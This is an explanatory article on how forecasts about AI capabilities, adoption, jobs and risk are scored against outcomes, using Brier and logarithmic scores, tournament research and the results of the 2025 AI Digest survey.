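# Checking forecasts of AI's transformative impacts against what happened

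## What does it mean to check a forecast about AI against the outcome?

Checking a forecast about artificial intelligence means waiting until the date it refers to, finding out what happened, and measuring how far the forecast was from the outcome. People have been forecasting what AI will be able to do, and how it will affect work, the economy and human safety, for about as long as the field has existed. The forecasts come from surveys of researchers, public platforms where anyone may enter a probability, economists' projections, and essays that describe a coming year in detail. Many of the tools for checking them come from meteorologists, who have argued about how to check forecasts for well over a century. The practice is still new for AI, and many of the forecasts people care about most concern events decades away.

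### From a claim to a question

Nobody can check the claim that AI will transform work as it stands. It has no date, it leaves open whose work will change, and "transform" could mean anything from office staff drafting emails with a chatbot to the end of paid employment. Someone who made the claim in 2024 could say in 2030 that it had come true, almost regardless of what had happened.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel, called LEAP, estimated what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The estimates can be checked against a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study that an expert panel selects, according to the copy of the question on the prediction-market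 site Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

The question now has a quantity, a place, a date and a source, plus a provision in case the source disappears. *Resolution* means deciding what the outcome of such a question was, under rules stated in advance. The *realised outcome*, or ground truth, is what happened, as established at resolution.

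Good rules are specific. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score* is about a composite measure of model ability. Its rules use the final published value for OpenAI's top model on 31 December 2025 and exclude any score labelled "estimate". Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is about a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) of remote work. If a successor version of comparable scope comes out before the end of 2026, the newest official version counts. An AI system counts only if it runs under realistic constraints and has no unfair advantage over the humans it is compared with. Someone still has to judge what is "comparable" or "unfair", but this requires much less judgement than deciding what counts as "transform".

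The work-hours question is precise but narrow, because it measures only the use of AI. Half of all working hours could involve a chatbot without any change in the number of jobs. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, publishes forecasts of employment itself. In its *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expected total US employment to fall by around 3% by 2035, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. Such forecasts change, and the live page, *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, has shown a median of −4% for the same year, so anyone checking in 2035 will have to specify which day's forecast they are using.

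### Subjects and forms

The examples so far differ in subject. A score on the Remote Labor Index measures *capability*, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. Hours of AI-assisted work measure *adoption*, and employment is an *economic effect*. Forecasts of *risk* concern harm, or the capacity to cause it. A capability can go unused for years, and wide use may not change employment, so a good record on one subject is weak evidence of skill on another. What people fear from AI is rare or hard to observe, so risk questions usually rely on a proxy. The forecasts scored later in this section were about what OpenAI would *report* about the dangers of its own models, not how dangerous the models were.

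Forecasts also differ in form. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, separates deterministic forecasts (a specific amount of rain, for example) from probabilistic forecasts and outlooks given in words, and matches each type with different methods of checking. AI forecasting has close equivalents of all three.

A point forecast is a single number, so its error is easy to measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best 2026 accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage points. To tell whether the expert thought 33% was unlikely or close to impossible, we would also need the probability they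 gave to a score that high.

Whole scenarios are the hardest to check because each one contains many claims. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* reproduces a scenario that the institute showed to its panel. In it, AI writes respectable short stories but needs heavy human help with novels, makes a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major-label release, and books a week's family holiday. No car drives itself everywhere, and household robots can make a cup of coffee. If all of that came true except the coffee, whether the scenario was right would depend on how many details had to match. If every detail must match, even a scenario made up of likely claims can easily fail. Ten independent claims, each 90% likely, all come true only about 35% of the time.

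To get around this, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. That prediction can be checked, but it is a forecast of a vote. A panellist who feels sure that a slow-progress scenario will fit best, but expects 45% of the panel to disagree, will answer 55% without believing the scenario is 55% likely. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, objected that the institute had reported these shares as probabilities, and the institute reworded its report.

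### Two ways for a probability to be good

The theory of checking forecasts is best developed for probabilities on yes-or-no questions, and most of what follows concerns them. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and can't be judged from a single one.

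Forecasters need *discrimination* as well as calibration, meaning they should give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worked through ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A person who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anybody deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

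The opposite failure also occurs. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) also tabulated 85 forecasts by their stated probability of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, and the frequency rose with each band, so the forecaster could plainly tell wet periods from dry ones. But in the top band, 80% and above, it rained only half the time. Brier advised adjusting the scale, which is much easier than learning to discriminate because it takes only arithmetic on the forecaster's past record.

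### Scores

A score combines both qualities in one number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer every time. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and older figures need to be halved to be comparable with modern ones. On the modern scale, his ten rain forecasts scored about 0.10, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21.

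The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score is zero or negative, and nearer zero is better. Conventions vary: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature treats them as losses. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ in how they penalize confident errors. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, and at 99.9% the score is only slightly worse, at 0.998. The logarithmic score goes from −4.6 to −6.9, and at 100% it is minus infinity, so the forecaster's average stays at minus infinity however good the later forecasts are.

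The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome because scoring by the plain distance rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely. Stating 60% gives an expected distance of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40, which is a better score. Anyone who cares about the score will therefore overstate their confidence. Brier had this kind of problem in mind when he complained of forecasters "playing the system". Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability they believe. The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they state.

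Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, so the forecaster can influence only the first, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The logarithmic score is also proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the expected score of a forecaster who knows the exact chance of an event. It is 0.25 when that chance is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%. A low score may reflect skill or easy questions, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

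### Three forecasts about OpenAI

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Some of the questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of danger. Respondents forecast whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model at medium or above for cybersecurity before any safeguards, one at high or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), and one at medium or above for autonomy, meaning roughly the ability to act and adapt without human control. All three questions resolved yes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The scores below are simple arithmetic on the median forecasts.

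| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| CBRN weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Mean | | | 0.26 | −0.72 |

A score of 0.26 means little without a *baseline*, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The crudest baseline is to answer 50% to every question, which always scores exactly 0.25 (and −0.69 on the logarithmic score). So the median forecast of several hundred interested people did very slightly worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of AI.

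Weather forecasters usually compare their forecasts with a baseline from the climate record, such as how often it has rained in Seattle on past Fourths of July. They often report a skill score, which measures a forecast's improvement over the baseline as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. On the scale Gneiting and Raftery describe, an ideal forecast scores 1, the baseline scores 0 and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0. Here the skill score is −0.03. They warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, though for the Brier score the gain from misreporting one's beliefs shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

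OpenAI's risk levels had no history comparable to a climate record, since the framework dated only from 2023. A "no change" baseline, which gives each rise a probability of zero, scores 1.0 here, the worst possible result, and makes the median forecast look very good by comparison. An "every level rises" baseline scores a perfect 0. Someone who picks one after seeing the outcomes can reach whichever verdict they like, so the rules should specify the baseline from the start.

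Even with the baseline settled, three outcomes are weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose that 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly the right probabilities and that the three events were independent. The mean Brier score could still have been anywhere from 0.12 to 0.42, and the forecaster would have lost to the 50% rule about 40% of the time. The events are also probably not independent, because one company rates its own models in all three areas, and that would make the evidence weaker still.

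The verdict also depends on how the CBRN question is resolved. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, wrote that the question would resolve as ambiguous because the new version tracked CBRN dangers differently. The later results count it as a yes. Without that question, the mean over the remaining two is 0.14, which is better than 0.25. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, the same question on another platform, still showed a 10% chance and no resolution in July 2026. A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40% and never resolved as yes or no because OpenAI had dropped the category.

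### People with a record

Another way to judge a forecast is to compare it with other people's, especially those of *superforecasters*, who were selected for their measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The company Good Judgment Inc. maintains the pool of people given this label. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of them qualified through the original tournaments, and the company added others for their accuracy on Good Judgment Open, its public site for geopolitical questions. The same paper cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. Some people finish near the top of any large tournament by luck, but the same people are unlikely to keep doing so by luck alone. Because this evidence comes from geopolitics, it doesn't establish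 whether the skill carries over to AI.

### Outcomes and reasons

An event that happens after a forecast of 30% does not prove the forecast wrong, since things with a 30% chance do happen. We can judge the reasoning behind a forecast separately, as the CBRN question shows. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach the high level either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI's analysis finds that argument correct so far. But the respondents were wrong about the second route, because they did not expect models to help novices much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

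So a sound argument led to a poor score because it covered only half the question. A respondent could just as easily have scored well with a mistaken expectation. Someone who said 90% because they expected a novel AI-designed weapon would have received an almost perfect 0.01, even though, as far as Epoch AI's author knows, that expectation has not come true.

Reading forecasters' reasons is therefore useful, but it has its own weaknesses. Some respondents had thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher level of danger. The analysis treats this as at most a small part of the explanation for the low forecast, since the same reluctance should have held down the other risk levels, and they rose. That inference is fair, but it was made after the outcome was known, when an argument for the wrong answer tends to look weaker than it did beforehand. There are also few rationales to read.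 317 people answered the question on AI companies' revenue, but only 33 rationales were available.

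## What is gained by checking, when many forecasts are hard to score?

There are several arguments for checking forecasts, and they depend on different amounts of evidence. One is that checking identifies good forecasters, which takes many outcomes. Three outcomes were too few to show whether several hundred people had forecast OpenAI's risk ratings well, and many questions about AI have no outcome yet. Someone could reasonably doubt, on this basis, that checking is worth the trouble. Another argument is that checking requires precise claims, and people can make a claim precise before any outcome is known.

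### Whom to believe

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The experts made about 28,000 predictions. On average, they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same (Cato Unbound, *About this Issue*).

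The scores also showed that some experts forecast better than others. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything through one big idea and "foxes" for people who draw on many smaller ideas. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and that knowledge of the subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

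Without scores, audiences have to choose experts some other way, and confidence is a bad guide. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing a guest who is sure that a coup is coming rather than one who thinks little will change. Tetlock says that such confident pundits are, on average, the worse forecasters.

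Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), by an economist who usually defends experts against the public, objects that the sample of questions was severely selected. If the questions were unusually hard, experts would look closer to guessing than they are on routine matters. That would weaken the comparison with guessing more than the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, since hard questions are hard for both.

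A stronger test began in 2011, when IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) is the winning group's report on the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned them to training or no training, and to work alone or in online teams. The most effective training was a 45-minute course in probability, which taught people to look for a reference class (a set of similar past cases), to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people, became the first superforecasters, and the researchers put them in five elite teams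 for the second year.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, halved to match the modern scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Regular team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Regular team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
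| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, compared with untrained people working alone, trained people working alone scored about 8% better and untrained people in teams scored about 18% better. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, but training helped over the year as a whole. The superforecasters were well ahead throughout.

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that, after their first-year success, top performers avoided falling back towards the average two years in a row. This result is harder to interpret because the superforecasters now worked in elite teams, where they had one another's help and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in regular teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) provides evidence that doesn't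 depend only on the elite teams. It covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over the same two years and finds skill "surprisingly consistent over time".

The tournament didn't isolate the effect of scoring, because all participants could see their own Brier scores and there was no unscored group to compare them with. The results are good evidence that checking identifies better forecasters and that training and teamwork improve them, but much weaker evidence that people improve because they are scored.

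They also show why one outcome is a bad basis for choosing whom to believe. In September 2011 the forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best of them started at around 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, while untrained people working alone did slightly better at about 0.66, so ranking forecasters on that question alone would have favored the wrong group.

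### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that every forecaster makes. The only way to find a shared error is to compare forecasts with outcomes. When Tetlock's political experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. The tournament forecasters were much better calibrated but still overconfident overall, most of all when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people failing to update.

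Shared error is a particular worry with AI because agreement among forecasters can look like evidence that they are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and the report treats this consistency as strengthening the evidence. It also warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. It is very hard to tell whether the forecasters are right or have made the same mistake until some of the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

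A bias found in one field may not hold in another. Tetlock says people expect more change in the short run than happens, but the AI experts' median forecast for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low. Applying a correction from political forecasting would have lowered that forecast further and made it worse.

### Forecasts that are still open

Once forecasters know about an error, they can correct predictions that have not yet resolved. Open Philanthropy, a funder whose areas include risks from advanced AI, had the data to try this. Its staff often attach probabilities to what they expect a grant to achieve. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 such predictions by March 2022. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false, and another 1,448 were not yet due.

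The mean Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, which is a fair baseline because about half of the predictions came true. Calibration was good overall, so most of the room for improvement was in discrimination. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that discrimination requires gathering information about each question, whereas staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

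Calibration was worst for predictions made with more than 90% confidence, where only five of eight came true. The sample is small, but Prieto's method for estimating uncertainty gives a 90% interval of roughly 35% to 83% for the underlying rate, and even the top of that range is below the confidence staff expressed. Prieto suggests that the typical predictor should lower forecasts that feel "almost certain", and staff could apply this advice immediately to predictions that are still open.

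It is unclear whether such advice works. In slides from June 2022, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto reports that accuracy didn't seem to be improving over time. Prieto also admits that the record has weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have chosen easy events or given themselves the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mainly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and these may differ from the predictions that were scored. Prieto also formed all of the hypotheses after looking at the data.

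Predictions with longer horizons were about as accurate as those with shorter ones, but only 13% looked four or more years ahead, which limits what this shows about long-range forecasting. Staff also chose what to predict, so they may have avoided distant questions that seemed too hard. Using resolved forecasts to correct an open one makes sense only if the open one has the same error. That is plausible for two predictions by the same person about grants, but much less obvious for a benchmark score next year and unemployment in 2040. Whether skill carries over between such questions needs separate evidence.

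### Old claims and exact wording

Checking also makes it harder for people to reinterpret what they said. Luke Muehlhauser, in an internal Open Philanthropy document that Prieto summarises, says that people easily forget what they expected of a grant, and how confident they were, unless they wrote it down. Open Philanthropy gives this as a reason for keeping records but did not test it. A written record can still be read generously later, especially when forecasters grade their own work. Specific, dated claims, like many in the 2025 scenario AI 2027, leave less room for this and let outsiders do the grading.

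Some of the benefit comes before a forecast can be scored. In Muehlhauser's example, a colleague writes that a grantee "seems likely" to reach a milestone, which could mean a 55% or a 90% chance. Whoever approves the grant may care a great deal about the difference, and can immediately find out what the colleague meant by asking for a number.

Exact wording matters at least as much for AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A person who says that AI will replace human workers by mid-century may not have noticed that these are different claims. Learning that the median forecasts are 69 years apart is useful now, whether or not either proves right.

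Asking for precision doesn't guarantee it. Open Philanthropy's form requests a probability and a date, yet 57 predictions had no end date, so they could only resolve as true. Staff left another 115 unassessed, in some cases because the wording was too vague. Precise predictions can also be less relevant, since the events that are easiest to define are often not the ones that matter. Prieto reports that some staff saw little value in writing predictions because the predictions had so little bearing on decisions.

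### What is a milestone worth?

The value of checking a forecast depends on what someone would do differently after seeing the result. Suppose a fast and a slow model of AI's pace are equally likely to be right. Preparing means a loss of 3 in either case. Being unprepared means a loss of 10 if the fast model is right and no loss if the slow one is.

Cost of preparing = 3

Expected cost of not preparing = 0.5 × 10 = 5

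With no further information, it is better to prepare. Suppose we can also check a milestone, such as whether an AI system completes a month-long software project by a certain date. The milestone has a probability of 80% under the fast model and 20% under the slow one, so its overall probability is 50%. If it happens, the probability of the fast model rises to 80%. The expected loss is then 8 without preparing and 3 with preparing, so preparing is still better. If it doesn't happen, the probability of the fast model falls to 20%. The expected loss without preparing is then only 2, so it is better not to prepare.

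Expected cost after seeing the milestone = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5

Seeing the milestone first is therefore worth 0.5. The gain comes entirely from cases where the milestone does not appear and the decision-maker avoids an expense that now looks unnecessary.

A less informative milestone can be worth nothing. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the fast model's probability is above 30%, because 30% of 10 is 3. If the milestone had probabilities of 60% and 40% under the two models, its absence would leave the fast model at 40%, and the decision-maker would prepare regardless. Checking is also worthless for decisions if nobody is willing to act on the result. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, such as professional examinations, and that none of these changed policy dramatically on its own.

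If delay adds a loss of more than 0.5, preparing immediately is better than waiting to see the milestone. To express this as a risk, let r be the chance, if the fast model is right, that the full loss of 10 occurs before anyone can act on the milestone.

Expected cost of waiting = 2.5 + 2.8r

This passes 3 when r is about 0.18, so a person who thinks the chance of being overtaken in the fast world is more than roughly 18% should not wait. The RAND report raises the same difficulty about AGI. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, people may have to make the most consequential decisions before they have the evidence that would settle them.

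I think this objection is a good argument against waiting, but checking doesn't always require waiting. Anyone can score forecasts that have already resolved without delaying anything. People can also start preparing and use the milestone to decide whether to finish. Suppose the first stage costs 0.6 and the remaining 2.4 can safely be spent later. The expected cost is then 0.6, plus a half chance of paying 2.4, plus a half chance of stopping and accepting an average loss of 2. The total is 2.8, which is still less than the 3 that both stages cost together. The advantage disappears if the first stage costs 1 or more.

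Delay also does more harm with some policies than with others. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to what systems can do in tests, before anyone deploys them widely. Policies for displaced workers can respond more to observed effects on jobs and wages, although governments would need years to build retraining and benefit systems, and sudden automation could overwhelm them. The worry that feedback will come too late is therefore somewhat weaker for gradual economic change than for dangerous capabilities.

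### Planning without a date

RAND's general advice is to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AGI in the same way. They would ask how to prepare for a range of futures rather than when AGI will arrive.

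The same report recommends independent validation of the influential models behind AGI forecasts. Outsiders would challenge the models' core assumptions, test how sensitive the results are to them, and systematically compare predictions with outcomes. The institutions doing this work should be independent of the organisations whose futures they are predicting. This recommendation is in slight tension with the advice on planning, because a scenario can be useful for planning even if it never happens. According to the report, better forecasting still helps planners know what to watch and when to revisit a plan.

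The worked example illustrates a further reason. A planner who declines to estimate the chance of the fast world still has to decide whether to spend 3, which makes sense only if that chance is above 30%. The decision still depends on a probability, but one that is harder to check because it is unstated. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that catastrophic tail risks, very unlikely events with very large consequences, can be used to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

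The report's claims about forecasting also need some checking. It discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting. The human researchers say they verified every citation after finding that some drafts misattributed quotations or cited papers that did not exist.

Two of the report's claims rest on the 2014 tournament paper by Mellers and colleagues. The first is that systematic tracking of accuracy can identify people and methods that substantially outperform baselines. The paper broadly supports this, though the best forecasters were also moved into elite teams, which complicates the result. (The paper uses "tracking" to mean this grouping, as in schools, rather than record-keeping.) The second claim, that weighting forecasters by their track records can substantially improve accuracy, may well be right, but the paper doesn't demonstrate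 it. It mentions only that the group's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights and made two other adjustments, and it refers readers elsewhere for the details.

One of RAND's main proposals is to run frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and use the results to weight longer-term forecasts by credibility. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that extending these weights to distant questions is still an open problem.

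## How have forecasts of AI capabilities turned out?

RAND's proposal for frequent tournaments on AI milestones has some precedents. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest with prize money for forecasters who predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. Progress was also faster than forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, but slightly slower on a test of whether image classifiers can cope with pictures altered to fool them. After seeing these results, Steinhardt and forecasters on Metaculus made new predictions for 2023, which came much closer.

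The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. These early results suggest that people underestimate AI progress, but later results are more mixed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who forecast OpenAI's risk ratings in AI Digest's survey also predicted five benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith and colleagues promoted it on Twitter and through AI Digest's mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, and their followers may have taken part.

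The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

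The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the benchmark's starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
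| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A forecast of no change would have been less accurate on all five, but that forecast is easy to beat when scores are already rising.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath landed within a point of the outcome, but partly by luck. In December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%. This was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Epoch AI's analysis puts the early median about 30 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high, and the combined median fell between them.

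The biggest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and the organisers caused some of it. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which would give 72% from the correct starting point and halve the error. After reading the few dozen written rationales, Epoch AI's author suggests that some respondents also failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and that many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might bring more scrutiny.

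The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that many companies optimise their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle range. The author thinks both arguments are broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

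Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error on that question. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and over a third did. Averaged across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is close to perfect calibration. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Because all the intervals on a question are checked against the same outcome, this is closer to five tests than to several hundred.

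### Money, danger and public concern

The same people did much worse on revenue. They forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

An outdated starting figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. Respondents saw total revenue of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI's author estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The rest of the error is because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

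By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, but about 0.6% did, up from around 0.4%. Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings had mixed results, and the main miss was the rise in CBRN risk.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, came third in the survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to be only about $17 billion. She points out that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

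### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally. On the benchmark questions, the mean score was −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still appear about 39% of the time.

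The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, notes that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" indicate that human-level AI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning supports their dates too.

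People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI's analysis gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, a question that benchmark scores can't settle.

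A second survey, for 2026, closed on 25 January of that year. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. They run to the end of the year, so nobody can score all the forecasts before then.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

Some forecasters write scenarios instead of answering separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular and companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model, and both happened. He underestimated progress on the board game Diplomacy. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022. He also imagined AI propaganda and censorship dividing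 the internet into separate ideological territories, but nothing on that scale has occurred. The story gives no probabilities, so it can't be scored like a survey. Its reputation also owes something to selection, because few people go back to stories from 2021 that turned out badly.

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, contains many more numbers. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

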